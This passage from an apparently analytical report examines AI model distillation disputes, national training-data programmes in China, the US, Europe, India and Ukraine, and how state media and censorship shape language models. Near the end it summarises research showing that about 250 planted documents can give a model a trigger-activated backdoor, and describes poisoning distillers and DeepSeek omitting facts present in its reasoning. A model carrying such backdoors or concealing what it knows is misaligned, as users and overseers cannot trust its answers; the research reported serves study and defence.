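None of these sources estimates how much of the improvement came from distillation, and a percentage might mean little. In the programming example, the student model needs imitation to get its first successes and reinforcement learning to turn them into a reliable skill. It would learn little if either were missing, so the improvement can't be neatly divided between them. It would be more useful to estimate how many months later the Chinese models would have arrived without answers from American models.

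A controlled experiment could answer part of this. Researchers could train two copies of one base model with the same computing power and reinforcement learning, but give only one copy a teacher model's answers. They could then measure how much extra training or expert-made data the other copy needed to catch up. A university could do this with an open-weight model, though only frontier developers could test it at full scale. If the copy without the teacher needed little of either, the claim that distillation is the main reason would be hard to defend.

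If the outputs of Anthropic's most advanced models were an important source of training data for Chinese companies, Chinese progress in the skills where Anthropic led should have slowed after those models were shut down worldwide in June 2026, provided the interruption was long enough. Two models that give the same unusual wrong answer may have learned from the same source, but the web is full of chatbot answers, so a model can also pick up another's mistakes from ordinary web pages. The companies' own training records would be the most direct evidence, but the companies have no reason to publish them.

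### Remedies and their weaknesses

Distillation is not illegal in itself, and Osmonbekov (2026) reports in Fortune that existing US export controls don't cover it. The American companies therefore rely on contracts and on laws written for other purposes. The table below draws on Just Security and on *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a congressional commission by Lohn (2026), a researcher at Georgetown University.

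| Remedy | What it could do | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Terms of service | Let a developer close accounts and sue for breach | Hard to enforce against a company in China |
| Computer fraud law | Punish access gained with false credentials | Unclear whether it covers distillation; suspects are out of reach |
| Digital copyright law | Punish copying of protected material | Unclear whether it covers distillation |
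| Trade secret and economic espionage law | Punish theft of secrets | Answers sold to customers may not count as secrets |
| Entity List | Require a licence for American technology | Leaves other ways to get computing power |
| Blocking sanctions | Freeze assets and stop most dealings with Americans | China could retaliate |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Make distillation of this kind explicitly unlawful | Still a bill in April 2026; Lohn doubted that it had enough teeth |

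Just Security recommends starting with the Entity List and moving to blocking sanctions only if the companies continue, with clear conditions for lifting them. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened both measures in July. Z.ai was already on the Entity List, yet the agencies accuse it of having distilled billions of tokens by mid-2026. The government had listed it for helping the Chinese military, so its case doesn't clearly show whether a listing for distillation would deter companies. But it does show that a listed company may have little more to lose by continuing.

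Stronger sanctions carry higher risks. China could restrict exports of rare earths, for which the United States has few substitutes, and companies around the world that build on Chinese models would face disruption. An agreement between the two governments would need a shared definition of improper distillation and a way to gather evidence and confirm violations, as The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) points out, but the governments have neither.

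The White House had chosen milder measures in an April memo, mainly sharing information and helping companies coordinate, and Lawfare called them underwhelming. The September advisory goes further and suggests that developers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Lohn reports that leaked Anthropic code already contained a routine designed to poison models built to copy the company's product. The Next Web objects that customers wrongly suspected of distilling would get worse answers and have no way to know.

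Critics also object that the accusers trained on other people's work without permission. Elon Musk, who owns a competing developer, called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Just Security replies that the Chinese companies used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, that authors can sue American developers in American courts, and that the government has a security interest regardless of who behaved worse. It cites Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models, and research suggesting that distilled models can lose the safeguards of the models they were trained on.

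Fraud is a good reason to punish false accounts, but it doesn't make learning from the answers theft. OpenAI and Anthropic defend training on books as fair use, and would have to explain why training on a chatbot's answers is different. The ROSS ruling helps them somewhat, because a distilled model competes with the model it learned from much as ROSS's tool competed with Westlaw. But Westlaw's editors wrote those headnotes, whereas American copyright law doesn't protect text without a human author.

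### Shorter leads and less open access

Distillation limits how long a leader can profit from its investment. Suppose a developer spends $2 billion on a model and earns $400 million a month from it until a rival offers an equivalent and competition removes the profit. A seven-month lead would bring in $2.8 billion, but a four-month lead only $1.6 billion, less than the model cost. Customers gain from the lower prices, but they could lose out later if the leader decides the next model isn't worth the expense.

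Distillation doesn't spread power very far. A company still needs chips, engineers and a good base model to make use of a rival model's answers, so most of the benefit goes to perhaps a dozen developers that are already close behind. The researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University also warned that developers who rely too much on distillation could come to depend on others' breakthroughs. But when a Chinese developer publishes its model, startups and universities everywhere get abilities they couldn't have afforded to develop.

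According to Sequoia, American startups can lawfully train on Chinese open-weight models, some of which may contain abilities taken from American models, but they have no lawful way to learn directly from the American models. The terms that bar Moonshot from training on Claude's answers also protect Anthropic from small American competitors, and a law that made breaking those terms a crime would strengthen that protection.

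Distillation also gives leading companies a reason to restrict access to their models. Anthropic has tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and startups, which also burdens legitimate users. Companies can also hide a model's reasoning, refuse customers in some countries, or withhold the model altogether. Kratsios predicted in April that abilities gained through distillation would not last as detection improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

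Keeping a model secret is the surest protection, because rivals can't train on outputs they can't see. A developer could use a secret model for its own research, distil it into weaker products for the public, and keep a lead that no outsider could measure. Lohn said in April that China had more reason to steal Anthropic's Mythos, which was not then open to the public, because it couldn't find out what the model could do by trying it.

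## Governments as collectors of industrial, scientific and battlefield data

Distillation can only pass on what some model has already learned. Steel mills' sensor logs, hospital records and drone video of front lines rarely reach the web, so models have learned little from them. Governments hold some of these records and can pay or order others to produce more. China has the largest programme of this kind.

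### How China built its system

China's 2016 five-year plan called data a "basic strategic resource". In April 2020, the leadership named data a factor of production, alongside land, labour, capital and technology. *The People's Republic of Data* (2026), a staff paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, compares the policy with China's treatment of urban land, which the state owns and leases to users.

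China's Data Twenty Articles, a framework from December 2022, create separate rights to hold data, to process and use it, and to run products made from it, but leave open who owns it. A delivery company that records its drivers' routes can therefore sell a traffic dataset, while the drivers have no claim to the proceeds by default. The Commission expects the gains to go to whoever collects or processes the data, at least in the short run. Without ownership, however, collectors cannot be sure that their rights will last. In July 2026, the government published trial rules for registering these rights.

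The National Data Administration, set up in 2023 under the state planning agency, runs the policy. It inherited a network of data exchanges, which are state-supervised marketplaces that list datasets, verify buyers and sellers, and log each sale. The first opened in Guiyang in 2015. The share of data transactions that went through an exchange or were registered with one rose from under 5% in 2021 to about 20% in 2024.

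The exchanges' own sales look smaller. Those in Guiyang, Shenzhen, Shanghai and Beijing reported a combined 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion) for 2023, about 5% of a national market that the Commission puts at more than 200 billion yuan a year. The Commission warns that the published volumes conflict and may include deals that the parties only registered. Most companies still sell data directly to each other.

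The government also chose seven cities, including Chengdu, Shenyang, Hefei and Changsha, to build up data annotation. About 140,000 people label data there, according to Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026). Officials want this work to become more skilled. A draft plan from April, translated as the National Data Administration's *Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026), calls for a register of certified experts who would write material for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. American vendors sell this kind of material, so the plan could eventually give Chinese developers a domestic substitute.

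Training robots requires a different kind of data collection, because the web has plenty of text about folding shirts but hardly any record of the forces and joint angles involved. State-funded centres in Beijing, Tianjin, Shanghai, Hubei and elsewhere produce such records. Typically, a worker steers a robot through a task while the equipment records camera images, joint positions and the pressure on the gripper. A model then learns to predict the next movement from the camera images, much as a language model predicts the next token.

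Demand for this data is strong. The Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's list of datasets that Beijing companies wanted in June, *2026年第三批高质量数据集需求清单* (2026), includes video of hands manipulating objects, filmed from the worker's viewpoint. One entry requires 99% accurate labels and blurred faces. Qiu (2026) cites a national survey showing that the output of data for robots and similar machines grew by 478% in 2025, but the excerpt gives no starting volume.

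In June 2026, the National Data Administration issued its plan for industry datasets. It covers 19 sectors, from manufacturing and healthcare to public security, and five newer fields, including robots and self-driving cars. By the end of 2028, the government wants datasets in the main sectors that developers have tested in real use. *National Data Administration Launches Six Major Actions* (People's Posts and Telecommunications News, 2026) summarises the target without giving a number.

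According to Hoffman (2026), in *Databases Centralized for AI Development*, the programme officially defines "high-quality" data as data that can be used directly for training and improves a model's performance. The standards also cover a dataset's scale, security, range of uses and "correct" viewpoint, and exclude content that violates "socialist core values". An accurate collection of news articles could therefore fail on political grounds.

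A national platform, in trial operation since 29 April, catalogues the datasets and monitors their construction. The ministries and companies that made the files can keep them, an arrangement officials call "physically distributed but logically centralized". This lets the central authorities learn what data exists and who holds it without storing it all.

### What 1,565 petabytes amounts to

By the official count, China had about 120,000 high-quality datasets totaling 1,565 petabytes at the end of June 2026. A petabyte is a million gigabytes. The table combines that count with figures from Hoffman, Gao's *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (2025), Xinhua's *National Data Administration* (2026) and GDN Online (2026). The last column shows the average volume per dataset.

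| Date | Datasets | Total volume | Average size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2025 | 35,000 | 400 petabytes | 11 terabytes |
| End of 2025 | 100,000 | 890 petabytes | 9 terabytes |
| March 2026 | 116,000 | 960 petabytes | 8 terabytes |
| June 2026 | 120,000 | 1,565 petabytes | 13 terabytes |
| August 2026 | 126,000 | 1,815 petabytes | 14 terabytes |

The number of datasets nearly tripled in the second half of 2025 but barely rose in the spring of 2026, when the total volume jumped. If the older datasets stayed the same size, the 4,000 added between March and June averaged about 150 terabytes each. More likely, a few huge collections were added, existing ones grew, or officials changed what they count. Any of these would make the growth rate a poor measure of how much more a model could learn.

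The volume of a dataset depends mainly on the type of file. At about four bytes per token, Epoch AI's estimate of all useful public text, 300 trillion tokens, would fit into 1.2 petabytes. A petabyte of compressed high-definition video, at five megabits a second, runs for about 440,000 hours. The Chinese total is 1,300 times larger than that body of text, so nearly all of it must be video, images, scientific measurements or sensor logs. The total therefore doesn't suggest that China has more text for training chatbots than anyone else. According to the Jiangsu provincial government, a dataset that China Mobile built for developing large models is just over 10 terabytes, and much of it is probably more useful for a language model than a petabyte of factory video.

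Organisations also have reasons to create datasets that nobody needs. Since January 2024, Chinese companies have been able to record data on their balance sheets as an asset, valued at first by what it cost to produce. A company that values a dataset this way has little reason to ask whether it would improve a model. By the end of 2025, 136 listed companies had recorded 3.8 billion yuan of data assets. By March 2026, 417 unlisted companies had also recorded data as an asset, more than 300 of them local state-owned firms. Some local governments' financing companies then issued bonds supposedly backed by data to get around limits on local debt, and in June 2026 the authorities stopped approving new ones. According to the Commission, people in the industry expected the data behind these bonds to earn little.

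The Commission reports that 85% of the data on open government platforms was incomplete as of 2023, and that datasets on local exchanges are often duplicates. Officials also see a risk of duplication in annotation, and the April draft plan calls for preventing "homogenized, low-level redundant construction" as more regions set up annotation pilot zones.

Figures on use are much smaller than figures on supply. By 31 May, the national platform had released 1,350 datasets, about 1% of the 116,000 that officials had counted by March. The platform had been running for only a month, so this share should rise. Annotation in the seven pilot cities had been used to develop 260 models by the end of 2025. Yin and Liu (2026), in *Data emerging as accelerator of AI, innovation, report says*, report that the government of Guizhou, the province that hosts the Guiyang exchange, has opened more than 25,000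 datasets and that the province has 150 products made from public data.

The official definition of high quality requires a dataset to improve a model, but the totals don't include comparisons of models trained with and without a given dataset, so they don't show whether the programme is succeeding or failing. If only one dataset in a hundred taught models a skill they can't learn from public data, China would have about 1,200 useful datasets, which could matter a great deal for factory robots or medical models.

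### Platform companies before and after 2022

In the early 2020s, Chinese regulators worked to reduce large technology platforms' control over data. They stopped the stock market listing of Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group in 2020 and put pressure on the big technology firms for the next three years. China also passed laws on data security and personal information in 2021. In March of that year, the government's economic priorities for the next five years encouraged companies to open up data from search, shopping and social media. The Star's *China deals fresh blow to tech giants in reach for data* (2021) notes that China's top economic guidelines had never before mentioned opening data held by private companies.

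From 2022 the emphasis moved to commercial use, and the state began to offer its own data. Under what officials call authorised operation, a government body lets a chosen company process public records and sell products made from them. A company might use business licences and court records to produce a credit score, then sell the score without sharing the records. In December 2025 the deputy head of the National Data Administration called this "still at an early stage" (Fan, 2025, *China working to boost 'authorized operation of public data'*). Qiu reports that the volume of data under authorised operation grew by 54% that year. In August 2026, officials promised to expand the national registry of public data and to hold departments more accountable for developing their data (MLex, 2026, *China to unlock government data to fuel AI, emerging industries*).

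Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu, JD.com, Meituan and Didi now advise on the policy through round-table meetings with the head of the National Data Administration, according to China Services Info's *China to boost AI-focused data trading*. They have given up little in return. The Next Web's *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (2026) reports that Tencent's WeChat and ByteDance's Douyin do not share their data with outsiders. This matters more in China than elsewhere, because Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, compared with 49% for English, and much of what Chinese people write is inside those apps.

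The largest platforms can therefore train on their own users' posts, subject to privacy law, and also seek the state's records, while an independent developer such as DeepSeek or Moonshot AI can only seek the records. The policy still helps independent developers if access is open to all of them, since a second company can train on a public dataset at no extra cost to the state. But the Commission reports that local governments can grant firms exclusive rights to use a dataset, and that the central authorities are trying to prevent companies from profiting from a public asset without adding value.

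Local governments and state-owned firms gain income, and the balance-sheet rules make their accounts look better. Security agencies also gain, because exchanges log transactions and must give the agencies data on demand. Authors may lose, because the April draft proposed to "appropriately expand the boundaries of fair use under copyright" for AI. The Next Web reports that publishers have begun adding bans on AI training to their works.

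The Chinese state can order its own firms to contribute data, but it mostly has to persuade private companies outside the technology industry. Many of them regard their records as a competitive advantage or fear breaking a security rule. The industrial programme tries to overcome this reluctance by choosing leading firms in a supply chain and encouraging them to open datasets to their suppliers and customers. By the end of 2025, the National Data Administration and 26 ministries had selected 72 such firms for 140 dataset projects. A carmaker chosen this way could see much of its suppliers' production data, which would strengthen its position in price negotiations.

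### The American approach

The United States has no equivalent of the National Data Administration. According to the Commission, Washington has made no comparable decision to treat data as an economic asset, and federal agencies are not required to assess what their data is worth. The Commission's staff suggest that Congress consider requiring agencies to do so within six months. The federal open data site, data.gov, listed 363,521 datasets in August 2026, compared with 478,205 that Chinese local and provincial governments had published by 2025. Neither count is a good guide to how useful the data is.

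Federal policy concentrates on science. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for minimum quality standards for the biological, chemical and physical data used to train models. It also proposed secure computing environments at the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation, where researchers could use restricted federal data without taking copies away. Federally funded researchers would have to disclose the non-sensitive datasets that their AI models used.

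President Trump's executive order of 24 November 2025 then launched the Genesis Mission. It directs the Department of Energy to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific datasets through the American Science and Security Platform. Developers would use the platform to train models for particular sciences and to run AI agents that design experiments. When a robotic laboratory can run an experiment, the result becomes new training data. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, has described the same idea as "environment as data", according to Yin and Liu. Under this approach, how quickly a country's laboratories can run new tests matters more than its stock of old records.

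The order gave the department 120 days to identify its first data and models and 270 days, until August 2026, to try to show the platform working on at least one scientific challenge. In December 2025, the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and a few startups. In February 2026, it named 26 challenges. These are early steps, and they do not show how much federal data outside scientists have been able to train on.

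Outside science, the government leaves data collection to companies. One clear advantage over the Chinese system is that a developer that buys a training environment will test whether it improved the model and stop buying if it didn't. But no single company has much reason to pay for data that would also help all its competitors.

The Protein Data Bank is a good example of what public data collection can add. Scientists around the world have deposited the measured shapes of proteins there since 1971, partly because journals require it, and anyone may use them. Google DeepMind used about 170,000 of these structures to train AlphaFold 2, which largely solved the problem of predicting protein shapes. Every competitor had the same data, but DeepMind also had the chips and researchers to use it first. It later published predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins.

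### Europe, Britain and India

The European Union relies mainly on legal duties to share data. Its Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets users of connected machines obtain the data the machines generate and send it to another company. For example, a farmer can pass a tractor's records to a startup that predicts breakdowns, even if the manufacturer would prefer to keep them. The startup may not use the records to build a competing tractor. The largest platforms, the gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, cannot receive data this way.

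The Commission's Data Union Strategy, published in November 2025 alongside proposals to simplify the EU's data rules, adds "data labs" that would help companies and researchers pool, clean and anonymise data near the EU's publicly funded AI computing centres. Most of the strategy was planned for later years, so the Data Act has so far done more to change who can get industrial data.

The European Health Data Space is more ambitious. The regulation entered into force in March 2025, but its rules on reusing health data for research and AI will apply to most kinds of data only from March 2029, and to others, including genetic data, from March 2031. Once the rules apply, a company that wants to train a model on hospital records will need a permit from a national health data access body. It will work on anonymised or pseudonymised records in a secure computing environment and may take out only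 results that contain no personal data. Before taking out a trained model, a developer would presumably have to show that the model hadn't memorised patients' data. The regulation permits training algorithms but forbids uses such as advertising or making decisions that harm the people in the records.

Hospitals generally have to supply the data once an access body issues a permit. Patients can opt out of reuse, although national law may allow exceptions for some important public purposes. Companies across the EU will be able to request records that previously only a hospital and its software supplier could reach. As with the Google search data, the usefulness of this right will depend on the terms of the permit, and also on how quickly the access bodies process requests.

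Britain's governing party promised a National Data Library in its 2024 election manifesto, and the government later set aside more than £100 million for it. By January 2026, it consisted of a few pilot projects, including work to make the Met Office's weather data and the National Archives' legal records easier for AI systems to use. UK Biobank, an older institution, has delivered much more. It holds genetic, medical and lifestyle data on about 500,000 volunteers, who can withdraw. Researchers from universities and companies around the world can use the data if their applications are approved.

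In March 2025, India opened AIKosh, an online catalogue of datasets and models with tools for working on them, as part of its IndiaAI Mission. Government departments, research institutes and companies can contribute. The catalogue started with just over 300 datasets. By the end of 2025, the government reported more than 5,500 datasets, 251 models and 26,000 downloads, which is fewer than five downloads per dataset even if none of the downloads were models. Low use in the first year is unsurprising, and data in Indian languages could still be valuable because commercial developers have less reason to collect it. Contributors decide what to upload, so the catalogue does little to open records that their holders do not want to share.

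### Battlefield data

Military data is shared under different rules because its owner wants allies, but not enemies, to have it. It is also hard to replace. An image-recognition model that recognises tanks on a sunny training ground may fail when the tank is under a net, half hidden by trees, or filmed in the rain by a drone's shaking thermal camera.

Ukraine has the largest collection of such footage that any government has offered to others. Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a Ukrainian system that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had stored two million hours of it since 2022. At the bit rate used above, they would take up about 4.5 petabytes, or 0.3% of the official Chinese total. However, Chinese factory video could not replace this footage for training a drone to find an armoured vehicle, whatever its volume.

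Raw video is of little use for training a targeting model until someone labels it. Annotators draw a box around each object in a frame and record what it is, and the model learns to do the same on new frames. A drone with such a model can keep following a target after jamming cuts its radio link to the pilot. Footage of a strike also shows whether the attack worked, which provides another label.

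Ukraine first opened its battlefield data to its own industry. In January 2026, Brave1, the government's defence technology agency, and the American software company Palantir launched a secure "Dataroom" where Ukrainian developers could train models to detect and intercept attack drones. In March, the defence ministry said that allied governments and companies could also train models on the data, through a platform that doesn't give them direct access to the military's sensitive databases. Mykhailo Fedorov, the defence minister, had earlier called the data one of Ukraine's "cards" in negotiations with other countries.

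These terms let Ukraine share the benefit of its data while keeping control of the collection. If Ukraine closes an ally's account, that ally cannot train another model on the platform. Giving allies full copies would end that leverage and raise the risk of a leak, which might show Russia what Ukrainian cameras can recognise and so how to hide from them. Withholding copies does not fully protect this information, because a trained model contains some of it and Russian forces can recover a model from a crashed drone.

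Battlefield data loses value faster than most other data because both armies keep changing their drones, camouflage and jamming. A model trained on 2023 footage may not recognise the vehicles of 2026. New data is therefore worth more than the archive, and Ukraine's bargaining position would weaken if the fighting stopped. The footage also comes mostly from one landscape and one enemy, so an ally preparing for a war at sea would learn much less from it.

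Armed forces without recent combat use several substitutes:

- **Satellite and aerial images.** The Pentagon published xView in 2018, a public dataset with about a million labelled objects in satellite photographs. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has since contracted to spend up to $708 million on labelling.
- **Simulation.** The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, trained AI pilots in simulated dogfights before letting them fly a modified F-16. Over 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of the software, which shows how much a simulator had left out.
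- **Exercises.** Troops can record their own vehicles under realistic conditions, but the "enemy" uses friendly equipment and doesn't try to kill anyone.

China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its armed forces depend on these substitutes unless Russia shares its footage of the war in Ukraine. The United States can combine the same substitutes with records of its earlier operations and with access to Ukrainian data. That access may be the clearest case of an alliance providing training data that cannot be bought.

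### Who holds the data, who may train on it and who can refuse

| Programme | Who holds the data | Who may train on it | Who can refuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China's industry datasets | Ministries, state firms and private companies, listed in a central catalogue | Buyers, and companies that the state authorises | Private companies, for the most part |
| Genesis Mission | National laboratories, agencies and partner companies | Approved researchers and partners | Agencies and partners |
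| European Health Data Space | Hospitals and other health bodies | Anyone with a permit for an allowed purpose | Patients, with exceptions |
| UK Biobank | A charity | Approved researchers, including companies | Participants |
| AIKosh | Contributors and the platform | Registered users, on each dataset's terms | Contributors |
| Ukraine's battlefield data | The defence ministry | Approved Ukrainian and allied developers | The Ukrainian government |

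China and the EU differ most over who can refuse to share data. In China, a platform company can usually keep its data from competitors, but patients and drivers have little say once a public body decides to use their records. The EU's rules will reverse this for health data, since hospitals will normally have to supply records and patients will be able to withdraw theirs. In the United States, refusal depends on the data holder. A hospital can refuse a developer's request, but it can also remove identifying details from its records and sell them without asking patients, because federal health privacy law no longer covers the stripped records.

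The two approaches also have different drawbacks. If many patients opt out, a European model may work badly for people like them, a problem a Chinese developer would not face. But people who cannot refuse may avoid clinics or lie to doctors, which makes the records incomplete or inaccurate. Nobody yet knows how large either effect will be, because most of the European rules on reuse do not apply yet.

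The European permit is formally the most open in granting the right to train. An applicant needs an allowed purpose, whereas the American, Chinese and Ukrainian arrangements also involve selection by an official or a partner. Selection is easy to justify for weapons data but harder for weather data or company registers, which an extra user can use without reducing what is available to others. An exclusive licence for such data mainly transfers income from the losing companies to the government and the winner.

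Making data public doesn't guarantee that it will be widely used, as the AIKosh downloads and the incomplete files on Chinese platforms suggest. Someone has to clean and label the data and check that it improves a model, which a small company is less able to do than Alibaba or Google. A government that wants more companies to benefit would therefore do better to prepare a few datasets thoroughly, as the Protein Data Bank's contributors did over fifty years, than to publish many thousands that each user must repair.

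## What control of a training corpus lets its owner do

The owner of a training corpus can use it to make a model more capable and to influence the model's answers. The owner can also look up people whose records it contains, withhold it from rivals, and conceal what went into it.

### State media in training data

A government that controls its country's newspapers also controls much of the text that crawlers find in the national language. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced this text from Chinese newsrooms to American chatbots. They gathered 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus drawn from Common Crawl, for long passages that overlapped with these articles. About 3.1 million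 documents matched, or 1.64% of those searched, 41 times as many as came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded those sites would still leave most of the official text in the corpus.

Outsiders can't search OpenAI's or Anthropic's corpora, so researchers looked for traces of Chinese state media in the models themselves. They gave each model the first half of 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state media and counted how often it supplied the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, rates at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web.

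To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the team continued the pretraining of Meta's Llama 2 13B, whose original training data included little Chinese. Separate copies were trained on government-scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics, or random Chinese web pages. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the training had no effect. The other texts had smaller effects. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes, while the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country.

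The effect on commercial models is probably smaller than in the experiment. Llama 2 had little other Chinese text to outweigh the articles, and recently added documents influence a model more than earlier ones, as Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* acknowledges.

The commercial models do show the expected pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, but saw no difference on questions that weren't about China. The team then looked at 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. Where the press was less free, models described the government more favourably in the local language than in English. Messing, a co-author,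 repeated the audit on newer models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and this pro-government tilt.

People who write in Chinese may also view their country more kindly than people who write in English do, regardless of what the state does, and the audits cannot fully separate this effect from the state's influence. The best evidence that official text has an effect of its own is that scripted articles changed Llama 2 more than ordinary Chinese web pages did. The team has no evidence that any government was trying to influence chatbots.

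State media makes up very little of the English web. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found that it supplied 0.36% of the pages in FineWeb, another filtered version of Common Crawl, in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. Government-controlled outlets' share of those state media pages rose from 39% to 93%, but their share of all English pages rose only from about 0.14% to 0.18%. The last sharp rise in their share of state media pages, from late 2024, came mainly because independent public broadcasters blocked crawlers.

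State media supplied a larger share of the corpus's pages in languages with little text online, such as Uyghur (17.8%) and Belarusian (7.8%). Controlled outlets published about 59% of the Uyghur state-media pages, or roughly a tenth of all Uyghur pages in the corpus. Some of those pages may not come from Chinese outlets, because the ratings also class the American-funded Radio Free Asia as controlled.

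### China's rules on what a corpus may contain

China also regulates what developers put into a corpus. The 2024 *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* tells them to assess each source before collecting from it and to reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". If 60 of a forum's 1,000 posts broke the rules, the developer would have to reject the other 940 too.

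A Chinese national standard that took effect in November 2025 largely replicates an earlier document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The standard lists 31 security risks to check for in training data, users' questions and models' answers, but it isn't legally binding, according to ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*. CSET's translation of the earlier document says it is doubtful that officials can enforce its stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so hard.

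Developers may follow the standard anyway, because a chatbot that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment before release. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes a 2025 enforcement campaign, after which the internet regulator reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using "questionable data sources" and adopted strict crawling rules.

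### Corpus, later training or output filter

A chatbot may avoid a subject because its training corpus contained little about it, because post-training taught it to refuse, or because the company running the service filters its answers. Researchers can partly distinguish these causes.

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The non-Chinese models refused between 0% and 2.8%. Chinese models also gave false answers, one of which described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist.

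Refusals fell in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. This suggests that the corpus isn't the main cause, because switching to English should then have removed much of the gap between the models. That gap also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so it doesn't simply reflect weaker models. Pan and Xu suspect regulation, but caution that their comparison doesn't prove it.

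A test of models that interpret images found effects of both language and origin. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports how often answers adopted the Chinese state's framing:

| Where the developer is based | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China | 7.1% | 18.7% |
| Elsewhere | 1.6% | 6.4% |

Rates rise in foreign models when the language changes. This is consistent with a corpus effect, since Chinese censors don't regulate those models. Chinese models have higher rates in both languages, which suggests that their developers' choices add to the effect, but those choices include the corpus as well as later training.

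Facts that a model knows but rarely states are stronger evidence that later training shaped its answers. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied Alibaba's Qwen3 models on 90 questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models often answered falsely but sometimes gave the correct facts, so those facts must have been in their training data.

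Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave ten models identical political requests, changing only the country involved. Chinese models refused much more often when the request concerned China. They were also reluctant to help organise peaceful rallies in support of the government. A corpus full of official praise is unlikely to teach a model to refuse such requests, but Chinese censors have long suppressed collective action whatever its politics. Deliberate later training or filtering is a likelier explanation, although Liu and colleagues couldn't separate the causes.

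Output filters are part of the service that runs a model, so they don't carry over when the model is hosted elsewhere. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1 with mostly Western models on 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed significantly from those of the other models, but the answers from a copy hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not. *R1dacted* (2025) nevertheless found strong censorship in R1 itself, so DeepSeek's service and the model's parameters probably both contribute. The same researchers gave Alibaba's QwQ-32B 10,030 sensitive prompts and got only 13 clear refusals. Alibaba works under the same laws as DeepSeek, so those laws leave companies some discretion.

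Counting refusals also misses information that a model leaves out of the answers it does give. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek blocked only 12 of 646 sensitive topics outright, but its final answers often omitted things that appeared in its reasoning.

American models can also reproduce foreign restrictions. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, tested ten commercial models, nearly all American. On average, the models refused 34% of requests for political criticism about five countries with restrictive speech laws, and 14% about five freer countries. Some models cited laws against insulting a king, even though the testers were in Australia. This looks more like excessive legal caution than an effect of propaganda in the corpus.

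If a government can influence what chatbots say about it, its citizens may find it harder to learn what it has done and hold it to account. This could concentrate power within a state by letting a small group escape domestic checks. Researchers have shown that official text enters training corpora and can change a model's answers, and experiments show that chatbots can persuade people. But nobody has measured whether slanted answers make citizens less likely to protest or vote against a government.

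### Documents planted by outsiders

Outsiders can influence a corpus without owning it, by publishing text for crawlers to collect. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how much planted text it takes to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. About 250 documents were enough at every size tested, from models with 600 million parameters trained on 6 billion tokens to models with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of a corpus, which would mean 43 times as much planted text for the largest corpus as for the smallest.

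The planted behaviour was simple, though, and frontier models train on far more text than the tested models did. The result shows that a large corpus's size doesn't protect it, but it doesn't show that an attacker could plant a complicated political loyalty in a commercial chatbot.

Evidence about real campaigns is more disputed. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites, republishes pro-Kremlin articles in dozens of languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims spread by the network 33% of the time. NewsGuard tested 15 claims, using neutral questions, questions that assumed the claim was true, and requests for articles promoting the claim.

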